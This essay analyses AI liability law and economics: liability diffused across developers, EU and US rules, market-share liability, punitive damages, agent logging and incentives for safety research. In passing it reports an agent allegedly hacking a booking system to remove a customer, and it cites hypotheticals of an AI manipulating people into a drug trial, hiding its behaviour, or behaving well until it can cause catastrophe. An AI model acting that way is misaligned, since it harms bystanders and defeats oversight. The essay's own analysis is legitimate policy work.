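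The finding about adults of working age is also a reason not to expect too much from any liability rule. Carvell and colleagues suggest that workplace regulation, workers' compensation and the cost of replacing injured staff may matter more to employers than lawsuits. AI companies have similar reasons to be careful when the victims are their own customers, who can leave, but those reasons are weakest when strangers bear the losses.

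If a thousand companies each add a little to a harm and split the liability equally, none of them will pay for a precaution unless it prevents a thousand dollars of harm for every dollar it costs. A negligence rule does not help if each company acted reasonably, and a charge of the kind Segerson proposed would require collecting a thousand times the damage.

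## When no developer can be made to pay

A thousand companies that split a liability equally still pay for the whole harm between them. But in many cases, the companies would together pay for only part of the harm, or none of it. Victims bear the rest of the loss, so even companies that cooperate have less reason to prevent the harm.

What a company can expect to pay for a harm is roughly

expected liability = p × q × min(cH, A)

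Here p is the probability of the harm and H is its size in money. The law allows compensation for a fraction c of the harm, and q is the probability that the victims sue this company and win. A is the most the company can pay, and "min" means the smaller of the two amounts in brackets. Liability equals the expected harm only if q and c are both 1 and A is at least as large as H.

### How liability disappears

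Many victims cannot prove whose system harmed them. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, or which company made it. Suppose half of these victims find out that AI was involved, two-fifths of those can identify the company, and half of those win in court. Then q is 0.1, and a company whose system causes $10 million of expected harm a year expects to pay $1 million. It will buy only precautions that prevent more than ten dollars of harm per dollar spent, as if it were splitting the liability equally with nine other companies.

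Having several suspects makes proof harder, because a claimant normally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If one of three companies is certainly to blame but each is equally likely to be the one, the probability for each is one in three, and the claimant loses against all of them. If one company is 60 per cent likely to be responsible, it pays for everything and the other two pay nothing.

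Other contributions are too remote for liability, because courts usually reject claims for injuries the defendant could not have foreseen. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil, a law professor who wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI governance, describes a developer that publishes details of how it trained a model. Slower rivals catch up, and the leading companies rush and become less careful. If publication raised the chance of a $10 billion accident at another company by 0.1 percentage points, it would add $10 million of expected harm. The publisher's q would still be practically zero, and Weil doesn't think courts should try to raise it.

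Some harms are not compensable. Tort law, under which people sue over wrongs other than broken contracts, deals mainly with injuries and damaged property. Weil points out that AI-generated misinformation or election interference is unlikely to give anyone a claim. If $2 million of a $10 million harm consists of injuries and the rest is damage to public debate, c is 0.2, and the developer pays at most $2 million. Losses can also go uncompensated because they are too small to justify a lawsuit. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian case in which a user asked an agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer, who would have little reason to hire a lawyer.

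A contract with the victim can also limit what the victim recovers, although a contract between two companies cannot take away a stranger's right to sue either of them. If a customer loses $5,000 and the terms of service cap claims at a year's subscription of $240, the company avoids 95 per cent of the liability. JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). If customers can tell which agents are safer, those who bear the risk may pay more for a safer one, which would restore some of the developer's incentive to invest in safety.

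Finally, the company may be judgment-proof. Suppose a company has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and can pay only $5 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company's expected liability is only $5 million. Halving the probability would prevent $50 million of expected harm but save the company only $2.5 million. Halving the size of the catastrophe would save it nothing, because the harm would still exceed what it can pay. Insurance would raise the amount available to victims, but *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) reports that AIG and two other insurers want to exclude AI liabilities caused by systemic risks.

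Liability diffusion explains only some of the cases in which no developer can be made to pay. A single developer can also be judgment-proof or cause a harm that the law doesn't compensate. Having several developers can even make more money available for compensation, since three jointly liable companies that can each pay $5 billion can pay $15 billion together. Failure of proof depends most directly on the number of companies involved, so it matters most for step 2 of the argument.

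### A dinner order that passes through three agents

In a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan describes an agent from company X that hands a task to an agent from company Y, which calls an agent from company Z. Suppose the task is to order dinner for a man who has told X's agent that he is allergic to peanuts. X's agent chooses Y's meal-planning agent by itself, and Y's agent chooses Z's ordering agent. The restaurant receives an order for chicken in peanut sauce with no mention of an allergy. The man ends up in intensive care, and his losses come to $300,000. Each company's log shows that its agent completed its task, but none shows what the agents told one another, so nobody can tell which agent left out the allergy.

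#### European Union

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. Companies cannot use contract terms to avoid this liability to an injured person.

The man still has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused his injury. But if his claim is plausible, the directive lets a court order each company to disclose relevant evidence. If a company fails to do so, the court must presume that its product was defective. This duty covers only evidence that a company has, so a company that never recorded what its agent passed on has no record of it to disclose.

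Courts must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and that what is to be presumed is likely. The man can probably show the difficulty, but likelihood is harder to show because a one-in-three chance against each company may not be enough. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national legislation, notes that Finland and Sweden propose less demanding wording for the difficulty, but that would not help him show likelihood.

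His best claim may be against X alone. The directive presumes a defect when a product causes damage through an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, and an assistant that orders peanuts for someone who has just mentioned a peanut allergy has arguably malfunctioned. X could rebut the presumption by showing that its agent passed on what he said about the allergy, but it has no record of that. The man could also argue that the other two agents are components of X's product. A manufacturer is liable for defective components, including some digital services, if it authorised or consented to their connection to its product. If that argument succeeded, X would be liable whichever agent made the mistake. X might reply that it never agreed to these particular agents, and no court has settled whether designing an agent to choose which other agents it uses counts as consent.

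The directive also provides for joint and several liability, but this rule applies only to companies that are each liable in their own right, so it helps the man only after he has overcome these difficulties.

If the same three agents had instead bought him $4,000 of non-refundable flights to the wrong city, he could recover nothing under the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. It covers financial losses only when they result from one of these. Companies cannot claim under it. The misread coffee order and the retailers' inflated prices described earlier therefore fall outside it, as would many other harms between trading agents.

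Victims of those harms have to rely on national law, including contract law and claims based on fault. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made it easier to prove fault-based claims involving AI. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability legislation in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member replied that the existing AI Act was enough. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has taken a similar view of the AI Act, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

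Even for injuries, protection may be uneven at first. When Reed Smith surveyed the 27 member states less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law, and twelve more had draft laws. A person cannot normally enforce a directive against a private company, so victims in countries that miss the deadline may have to wait. A breach of mandatory safety rules is another ground for presuming a defect, but Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for many high-risk systems by 16 months, so the Act will help victims less at first.

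Under the directive, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The less researchers know about how agents from different companies fail together, the easier this is to prove. Countries can depart from this defence within limits. Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany is keeping it for most products.

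#### United States

An American victim would sue mainly under state tort law. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that courts have mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it is part of a physical product, so the victim would probably have to prove negligence. Ryan Calo, a law professor whom Axios interviewed in August 2026, also thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI companies if they consider the technology socially useful.

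Negligence claims don't always require technical evidence. Anat Lior, another law professor, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the car's data. In the dinner case, a court could use that reasoning to infer that something went wrong, but not with which agent. California courts have sometimes gone further. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder, and the state's supreme court required the doctors and nurses in charge of him to explain what had happened. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), it held two careless hunters liable because neither could prove that the other had fired the shot that hit a man's eye. *Summers* is less helpful to the man in the dinner case, because both hunters were careless and he cannot show that all three companies were.

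California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But X can still argue that Y's or Z's agent was at fault, and Srinivasan notes that the law gives no guidance on how to divide liability between companies whose agents combined without a human decision.

The man could also sue X for negligent supervision. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that American law can hold people liable for carelessly choosing or supervising those who act for them. They suggest that negligent supervision is the more likely claim when an AI agent selects other agents. The man could argue that X should have limited which agents its own agent could use, or made it check the final order. He would then need to prove that X was careless,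 but not which agent omitted the allergy. The same theory could be used against him, since he delegated the task to X's agent.

Even if a court can assign shares of responsibility, the amount the plaintiff recovers depends on state law. Suppose a jury assigns 40 per cent to X, 40 per cent to Y and 20 per cent to Z, and Y is bankrupt. The damages total $300,000, of which $120,000 is for medical bills and lost wages and $180,000 is for pain and suffering.

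| State | General rule | Amount the man recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | Joint and several liability | $300,000 |
| California | Joint and several for financial losses, several for pain and suffering | $228,000 |
| Texas | Several, unless a defendant is more than 50 per cent responsible | $180,000 |

The most relevant of several proposals before Congress is the AI LEAD Act, which was introduced in September 2025 and was still in committee when PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* summarised it. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products*, the bill would let courts hold a deployer (a business that puts an AI system to use) liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond their reach, and would make the two jointly and severally liable when both contribute to a harm. It would also void contract terms that unreasonably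 limit liability, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* explains. These provisions would not help a victim identify which of three developers was at fault.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a narrower bill in the autumn of 2026. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that it would impose civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents. Hawley had announced that it would cover reckless design by AI companies and reckless deployment by users, according to *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026). The bill may not cover an agent that drops an allergy from a dinner order, since that is not hacking and is not obviously reckless.

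Other federal drafts could weaken state law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) covers a House proposal to suspend such laws for three years. Either could displace AB 316, depending on its wording. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

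### Liability by market share

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's supreme court allowed a victim to seek damages from several companies when she could not identify the one responsible. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages, and Sindell later developed a tumour. About 200 companies had made the drug, and Sindell could not discover whose pills her mother had taken. The court held that if she sued companies that together had a substantial share of the market, each would owe damages in proportion to its own share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.

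The rule suits a drug that every company makes to the same formula. A company with 20 per cent of sales probably caused about 20 per cent of the injuries, so over many lawsuits it pays for roughly the harm it caused.

Suppose that in the dinner case, 100 customers a year each suffer a $300,000 injury because an agent left out an allergy, for a total of $30 million. X's agent is at fault in 70 of these cases, Y's in 20 and Z's in 10. All three agents handle every order, so the companies have equal market shares and each pays $10 million. If X halved its agent's errors, it would prevent $10.5 million of harm but save only $3.5 million. Market-share liability therefore restores liability but divides it equally, which weakens each company's incentive to reduce errors. It is still an improvement over no liability, because the three companies together bear the full $30 million and would gain from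 working together to reduce it.

A court could do better by having experts test the agents. If X's agent omits the allergy in 14 of 1,000 trials, Y's in 4 and Z's in 2, the companies would owe $21 million, $6 million and $3 million in proportion to their error rates. X would then save the full $10.5 million by halving its errors. But the experts would need the exact versions of the agents that handled the orders, and companies often replace their models. Judges may also be reluctant, since most American courts have refused to extend market-share liability to products that differ between makers.

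### Punitive damages for near misses

Market-share liability does nothing about harms too large for anyone to pay for. For those, Weil proposes charging companies before the catastrophe happens. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that courts should apply strict liability to advanced AI, as they do to blasting with dynamite, and add punitive damages, on top of compensation, when a smaller harm shows that a much larger one could easily have happened. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer severe side effects. The company would pay for their injuries and also for the risk that a similar system, better at hiding its behaviour, might have caused a disaster.

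The size of the punitive damages depends on how many near misses courts can expect for each catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $500 billion and a company can pay at most $1 billion at a time, including insurance. If there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, an extra $500 million for each one covers the whole risk. If there are only ten, the company would have to pay $50 billion each time, far more than it can. Weil gives the same two ratios and accepts that, with only ten near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages probably won't persuade developers to guard against the most extreme risks.

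In the dinner case, the lost allergy instruction might well be a warning, because agents that drop a safety instruction when ordering food could also drop one when ordering drugs for a hospital. But a court must still know which company to punish, so the proposal does not remove the problem of proof. It might work if the court first held X liable for failing to supervise the other agents, or divided the damages according to test results. American constitutional law is another obstacle, since the US Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. For a $300,000 injury, that implies a limit of about $3 million, far below the $500 million in the previous example.

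Weil also identifies harms that the proposal would not cover. If a dangerous system behaves well until it can do enormous damage, there may be no near misses to punish. Nobody can sue over structural harms such as election interference, which is still true under the proposal, and harms that result from a long chain of causes remain too indirect. Companies can move to countries with weaker rules, and a court may be unable to collect from a foreign developer that has no local assets. Governments are often immune from lawsuits, and money motivates officials less than it does companies. For extreme risks that give no warning, Weil suggests that regulators may have to approve systems before release, much as they do new medicines.

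The proposal also depends on research that doesn't yet exist. To set the punitive damages, a court must estimate how likely the larger catastrophe was and how much harm it would have done. Weil wants technical safety researchers to prioritize methods for making these estimates, but regards safety research as a public good that liability alone will not adequately fund.

### Whether better records would restore liability

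Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log of every handoff between agents. The log would record which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which company built it. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity, because without one even a complete log might not identify the company that built the agent.

Such records would let a court resolve the dinner case even if only Y and Z recorded what their agents received. If the allergy never reached Y, X's agent dropped it. If it reached Y but not Z, the fault is Y's, and if it reached Z, the fault is Z's. Y and Z would have reason to falsify their own entries, so the sender should sign each message, as in the signed logs that Reid and colleagues propose.

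Records improve q, the probability that a victim sues the right company and wins, but they do little about the other causes, such as a developer's bankruptcy or the lack of compensation for damage to public debate. They are also less useful when every agent worked as designed and the harm came from their interaction, because a court that knew exactly what had happened would still need a rule for deciding who pays. Srinivasan suggests either dividing the damages or presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent, X in this case, is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise.

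Incident reports could supply some of the missing information, but they have a similar weakness. Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticised the EU's draft guidelines on reporting serious AI incidents for assuming that a single system causes each one.

Whether companies will pay for logging depends on who bears the loss when records are missing. Suppose logging costs each of the three companies $1 million a year. If victims recover nothing without logs, the records would expose X, Y and Z to $21 million, $6 million and $3 million of liability, so none of them would keep logs voluntarily. If a court instead charges each company $10 million when it cannot tell who was at fault, logging reduces Y's liability by $4 million and Z's by $7 million. Both would pay for it, and their records would also be enough to identify X's errors. The EU directive puts some of the loss from missing records on X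 by making it rebut a presumption of defect, but Y and Z have less reason to keep records if victims sue X.

The companies also need common formats. Developing them benefits everyone, and some of that work is under way. The US standards agency NIST announced an initiative on AI agents in February 2026 that includes research on identity, and the open-source project OpenTelemetry has published conventions for recording agents' actions. Srinivasan argues that a legal duty to use such tools is still missing. If lawmakers imposed one, AI companies and their customers would pay most of the running costs, and governments would need to pay only for developing the standards and checking that companies follow them.

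## Why liability pays for less research than care

Suppose courts could trace every harm to the AI system that caused it, and every company could pay its damages. Each company would then bear the full cost of the harm its systems cause, so it would have the right incentive to take care. It would still do too little safety research, because its findings would also make other companies' systems safer, and liability doesn't reward it for that.

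Harm to outsiders and unrewarded research are therefore separate market failures, and a court can correct the first without correcting the second. The economists Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962) described the second failure for research in general. A company can usually collect only part of the value of what it discovers, so companies fund less research than is worth doing. This is why even Weil doesn't rely on liability to pay for research.

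### A research project for the three firms

In the earlier example, three companies' purchasing agents cause an expected $150 million of harm a year when nobody takes care. Suppose nobody has yet invented the testing programme that would let the companies take care. A $30 million research project would explain why the agents misread one another's orders. For a year, until new models replace the old ones, the published findings would let all three companies halve their agents' errors at no further cost. The project would prevent $75 million of harm, so it is well worth doing.

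If the firms share the liability equally, a firm that funds the project alone saves a third of $75 million, or $25 million. This is less than the project's cost, so the firm declines. A firm with half the liability would save $37.5 million, so it would fund the project even though its rivals would benefit for free. But if victims can prove liability only half the time, that firm expects to save $18.75 million, so it also declines.

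In general, a firm that cares only about its liability will fund a project alone if

s × q × B > R

Here s is the firm's share of the liability, q is still the probability that victims sue and win, B is the harm that the findings would prevent across all companies, and R is the cost of the research. If a firm bears a third of the liability and has an even chance of having to pay, it funds only research that prevents more than six dollars of harm per dollar spent.

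B also depends on how long the findings stay useful. If that were two years, a firm with a third of the liability would save $50 million and fund the project. Findings about one model's quirks may be obsolete within months, whereas a general explanation of why agents misunderstand one another could stay useful for several generations of models. Liability therefore gives a firm more reason to fund general research, provided that the firm expects to stay in business long enough to benefit.

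The next table compares the rewards for this project and the $20 million care programme, each calculated as if the other weren't available. The figures are in millions of dollars a year.

| Legal rule | Firm's saving from care that costs 20 and prevents 45 | Firm's saving from research that costs 30 and prevents 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability in equal shares | 15 | 25 |
| Strict liability, with each firm paying for the harm its own agent causes | 45 | 25 |
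| Segerson's charge, with each firm paying for all the harm | 45 | 75 |

Tracing harm to the agent that caused it triples a firm's reward for care but leaves its reward for research unchanged. A firm that pays only for its own agent's $50 million of harm saves $25 million when research findings halve that harm, the same amount it saves under equal shares. Signed logs and better courtroom evidence would therefore strengthen the incentive for care much more than the incentive for research, except where they raise q by letting victims win cases they would otherwise lose.

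Segerson's charge makes the project worthwhile for each firm. But each firm would save $75 million no matter which one paid for it, so each would rather wait for another to pay.

### Research under a negligence rule

In the earlier example, negligence gave all three firms a reason to take care, but it rewards research less than strict liability does. Suppose the testing programme now exists, the law requires it, and all three firms carry it out. The expected harm falls to $15 million, which the victims bear. A new $5 million project would reduce that harm by half, or $7.5 million. The firms owe nothing with or without the project, so they save nothing by funding it, even if they split the cost. Under strict liability, they would save $7.5 million between them and could gain by sharing the cost.

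Some research is profitable under negligence. A firm that automated the required tests and cut their annual cost from $20 million to $12 million would save $8 million a year. But research that uncovers a further precaution can cost the firm money. Suppose researchers find an extra check that costs each firm $1 million and prevents $2 million of harm. Once the finding is public, courts may treat firms that skip the check as careless. Each firm then spends another $1 million to avoid liability for harm that previously cost it nothing.

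Courts could instead treat a failure to investigate as negligence in itself. Shavell (1992) compared several such rules in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. In *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) summarise the finding that strict liability leads a party to learn the right amount about its own risk, while the effect of a negligence rule depends on its details.

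Suppose a company's new agent is equally likely to be harmless or to cause $40 million of harm, and a $15 million redesign would remove the danger. Without more information, the company should redesign the agent, because the expected harm is $20 million. If a $5 million test would reveal whether the agent is dangerous, the company can test first and redesign only if necessary, at an average cost of $12.5 million. Under strict liability, the company bears all these costs, so it runs the test whenever testing is worthwhile.

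A negligence rule can achieve the same result if courts require companies to investigate as much as is worthwhile. That may be feasible for a standard test with a known price, but it is much harder for open-ended research, because a court would have to decide how much a company should have spent looking for something not yet discovered. Shavell's analysis also considers only a party learning about its own risk, so it does not cover findings that help rivals.

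### When research increases liability

Besides reducing harm, research can help victims prove their cases, which the example so far leaves out. Suppose a firm is liable for half of the $150 million of harm, but so little is known about how the agents interact that victims win only a tenth of the time. The firm expects to pay $7.5 million. The $30 million project would halve the harm, but it would also show what went wrong, so that victims won half the time. The firm would then expect to pay $18.75 million in liability, $11.25 million more than without the research, in addition to the $30 million cost of the project.

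Research can weaken a company's legal defence by making a risk foreseeable. If the company's own report describes a danger, it is hard for the company to argue that nobody could have expected the injury, or to use the EU directive's defence for undiscoverable defects.

Chemical manufacturers have faced these incentives for decades. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argues that American courts in effect penalised manufacturers for testing their products and gave immunity to those that didn't. A person who develops cancer years after exposure to a chemical has to produce scientific evidence that the chemical can cause it. If the manufacturer never studied the chemical, there is often no such evidence, since victims and government laboratories can afford to study only a few chemicals. A manufacturer that finds a hazard supplies the victims' lawyers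 with evidence. Some courts protected companies that had done state-of-the-art research, but a company couldn't know in advance whether its case would reach such a court or whether its research would meet the standard.

Wagner reports that no toxicity research existed for more than 80 per cent of the chemicals in commerce. Basic screening cost only $2,000 to $4,000 per chemical, although a full study of whether a chemical causes cancer cost $2 million to $4 million. Much more was known where regulators required testing. A 1984 study by the US National Research Council found enough information to at least partly assess the health hazards of 94 per cent of pesticides and 92 per cent of drugs, but only about 10 per cent of unregulated chemicals.

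These figures show that the threat of lawsuits did not produce much testing on its own. They are weaker evidence that companies avoided testing because they feared what they would find. A manufacturer might skip even a $3,000 test because nobody would pay more for a tested chemical, and some untested chemicals probably reached few people. Wagner's argument also concerns latent harms such as cancer. Victims of immediate injuries can usually prove the cause more easily, so ignorance protects a company less in those cases.

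The chemical cases expose a weakness in Shavell's result for strict liability. Wagner points out that the result assumes victims can prove their case without the company's research. If that research would be the only evidence, a strictly liable company can still save money by not doing it. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner 2024) describes how companies, particularly in the biomedical field, have postponed or reduced liability by controlling the research on which such claims depend.

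AI companies have less control over the evidence. University researchers can buy access to several companies' agents and have them trade with one another, and they can study models with downloadable weights without permission. Ignorance protects a company most when research requires its private records, such as logs of how its agents deal with other companies' agents in ordinary use. It also gives more protection against liability for slow, scattered harms than for immediate ones, such as a dinner order that puts someone in hospital the same evening.

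Wagner proposes that courts make it easier for victims to prove causation when a manufacturer has not done a minimum set of tests. A similar rule for AI could apply to developers that had not tested their agents against other companies' agents. But running existing tests is care rather than safety research, so the rule would give developers little incentive to invent better tests.

Duties to publish can also discourage research. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models companies that can pay to find out how dangerous their products are. A bad result reduces sales less when companies may keep it quiet than when the law requires them to disclose it, because customers cannot tell whether a silent company found a problem or never looked. Companies therefore investigate more when disclosure is voluntary, but either rule can be better for society.

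In this model, disclosure duties discourage investigation when companies face no liability or a negligence rule. The duties make no difference under strict liability, since customers who expect full compensation don't worry about the risk. But many victims of AI harms aren't customers and won't get full compensation. Polinsky and Shavell also assume that every company sells a different product, so customers learn nothing about one company's product from another's disclosure. This assumption leaves the public-good problem out of the model.

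Liability insurance can give a company another reason not to test. Before the company in the testing example knows whether its agent is dangerous, an insurer might charge it $20 million, the average of the two possible losses. After a test, the premium might be zero if the agent is safe, or $40 million if it is dangerous and the company doesn't redesign it. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that under either strict liability or negligence, a company that dislikes this risk may prefer to buy insurance and remain uninformed. This probably matters more to small developers than to the largest AI companies, which can absorb a bigger premium.

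### Evidence on liability and innovation

Several studies have examined how liability affects innovation, with findings in both directions. A 1993 study of American manufacturers by Viscusi and Moore, cited in Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), found that innovation rose with expected liability costs up to a point but fell when those costs were very high. A company facing moderate costs may look for a safer design, while one facing very high costs may abandon the product.

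*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) studies a sudden increase in liability risk for US companies that supplied polymers for medical implants. Innovation in implants fell sharply compared with other technologies, but patenting of the polymers did not change significantly. One plausible reason is that suppliers could sell their polymers to other industries, while implant makers could not easily replace the polymers. If so, an upstream AI provider facing more liability might cut off risky customers without reducing its own research, and the downstream firms would suffer most.

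A second study of medical devices, Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, is more encouraging. It matched lawsuits with product launches by leading manufacturers. Companies that were sued introduced fewer new products, as did other companies selling the same type of device. Launches of other types of device did not decline, and the companies' patenting did not slow. Lawsuits also seem to have led companies to develop safer devices.

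This evidence suggests that liability can direct a company's research towards safety. But a manufacturer can patent a safer device and sell it. Product launches and patents don't show whether companies produced more knowledge that their rivals could use for free. On that question, the chemical industry is a closer comparison, because a finding about a chemical's safety helps every company that makes it.

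### Research that companies might fund anyway

Under the condition for funding research, large companies should fund a good deal of it. A firm with half the liability and a high chance of paying has reason to fund any project that prevents a little over two dollars of harm per dollar spent. Most leading AI companies are large enough to pay substantial damages. Trout found it very implausible that the giants among frontier AI companies could not pay a $20 billion liability, although many start-ups might fail.

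A large market share does most to encourage cheap research into harms that courts can attribute, such as those caused by a common way for agents to misread orders. A company with half the purchasing-agent market has an obvious interest in finding out why agents misread them. It has much less interest in studying a harm to which a thousand companies contribute, or one for which q is close to zero. Even two large firms may delay a worthwhile project because each would rather the other paid. If each has half the liability in the example, either would gain $7.5 million by paying for the project but $37.5 million if the other paid.

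Safety research can also make products more useful. Trout's main example is hallucination, in which a language model presents invented claims as fact. Customers dislike it, so a company that solved it would gain a large advantage over its rivals. Customers also dislike purchasing agents that order the wrong quantity of coffee. If a firm with a third of the liability earned an extra $6 million in profit by solving that problem, its total gain would be $31 million and it would fund the $30 million project.

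This covers research into frequent failures that annoy paying customers. It doesn't cover collusion between pricing agents, which benefits the retailers using them, and it does little for research into catastrophes so rare that customers never notice the difference. Trout also distinguishes refining established methods from exploratory research. Companies have put a lot of work into reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and improves both its usefulness and its behaviour. Developing entirely new ways of building safe systems requires a large upfront investment, and rivals can copy much of what it reveals. Trout, whose company insures AI risks, therefore expects a shortage mainly of exploratory work.

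Commercial value also makes a firm less willing to publish. In the example, the extra $6 million depends on customers finding the firm's agents more reliable than its rivals'. If the firm published its research and rivals used it to fix their own agents, much of that advantage would disappear.

Concern for reputation can lead companies to study harms that customers can see and connect with a particular product. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) explain that well-informed customers will pay less for a dangerous product or avoid it, but find it hard to judge how safe a complex AI system is. If a harm emerges slowly or passes through several companies' agents, customers may never learn whose product contributed to it. Trout adds that companies partly share a reputation. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident damaged the whole American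 nuclear industry, including operators that had done nothing wrong. A shared reputation gives every AI company some reason to want research into catastrophic risks, but each bears only part of the reputational loss, so each can still leave the research to others.

Employees' values may lead a company to research harms that will never reach a court, even when the research brings in no revenue. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, note that technology company employees have shown they care about the effects of what they build. The paper treats companies as purely profit-seeking to see how bad the incentives could be, not because Askell and colleagues think this is true.

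Wagner is more sceptical about staff values, at least in manufacturing. Unlike many doctors, product engineers work for a company, and a design passes through so many hands that no single engineer controls its safety. Wagner cites a study of nine companies in which senior managers' commitment had the greatest influence on safety research. AI researchers with rare skills may have more bargaining power than those engineers, but a company can still cut a programme that its staff value. As Trout notes, OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people.

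Finally, a company could keep its findings private or sell them. Suppose courts can trace the harm, and the findings from the $30 million project halve the errors of any agent whose developer has them. The company would save $25 million by using the findings itself. Each of its two rivals would save the same amount, so it could license the findings to them for $15 million each. Its total gain would be $55 million, which is more than the project's cost, so it would fund the project.

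Licensing works less well when courts split the liability equally. A rival that uses the findings prevents $25 million of harm but reduces its own liability by only $8.3 million, so it won't pay more than that. It may well refuse to pay anything, because the seller also saves $8.3 million when the rival uses the findings and so has a reason to give them away. Liability diffusion therefore weakens the incentive for research here by reducing what the findings are worth to each buyer.

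Research that produces a tool or service is also easier to sell than research that produces an explanation. A company can charge for testing software, a regularly updated set of attacks or access to a simulated marketplace, because customers need the product itself. Arrow pointed out that a buyer cannot judge what information is worth before receiving it, and by then has no need to pay. Wagner suggests that chemical manufacturers could use copyright to license their safety studies to one another. But copyright protects the text of a study rather than the facts in it, so the plan works best if the law requires each manufacturer to have its own study or a licence to use someone else's.

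If a company keeps its findings private, its rivals must repeat the work or their agents will go on causing harm. Suppose the project cost $20 million rather than $30 million, and courts could trace the harm. Each firm would save $25 million by doing the research itself. If none shared its results, the three firms would spend $60 million to learn what one could have discovered for $20 million.

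## What economic models of AI firms predict

The three firms in the earlier examples are equals that respond only to their legal bills. Real AI companies also buy models from one another, compete for customers and try to release products first. Four recent economic models cover these relationships, and their predictions differ on whether competition makes AI safer. All four are theoretical predictions of what profit-seeking companies would do under certain assumptions, and none includes a test against data from real companies.

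### A provider that leaves safety to its customer

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study an upstream provider and one downstream firm that adapts the provider's model for a market such as medical screening. A regulator first announces minimum safety levels for one or both companies. The companies then agree on how to split the revenue, the provider decides how safe to make its model, and the downstream firm decides how much safety to add. If either company declines to take part, neither earns anything. The key assumptions are that a safer product earns more and that each extra point of safety costs a company more than the last.

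Suppose two companies build a product that earns $1 million for each point of safety, and they split this equally. Each company's cost rises with the square of the points it adds, so 10 points cost $1 million, 25 cost $6.25 million and 50 cost $25 million. Each company stops at 25 points, because a 26th would cost it $0.51 million and earn it only $0.5 million. The product reaches 50 points and each company makes a profit of $18.75 million.

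Now suppose the regulator requires the downstream firm's product to have at least 40 points. The product already has 50, but the rule changes what happens if the provider invests nothing. Without the rule, the downstream firm would add only 25 points, and the provider's half of the revenue would be $12.5 million. With the rule, the downstream firm has to add 40, and the provider collects $20 million without spending anything on safety. That is more than the $18.75 million it earns by investing, so the provider stops investing and the product's safety falls from 50 to 40.

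The table compares this rule with two stricter ones. Profits are in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Points added by provider | Points added by downstream firm | Safety of product | Provider's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| At least 40 for the product | 0 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| At least 60 for the product | 5 | 55 | 60 | 29.7 | 0 |
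| At least 50 for the provider's model and 100 for the product | 50 | 50 | 100 | 25 | 25 |

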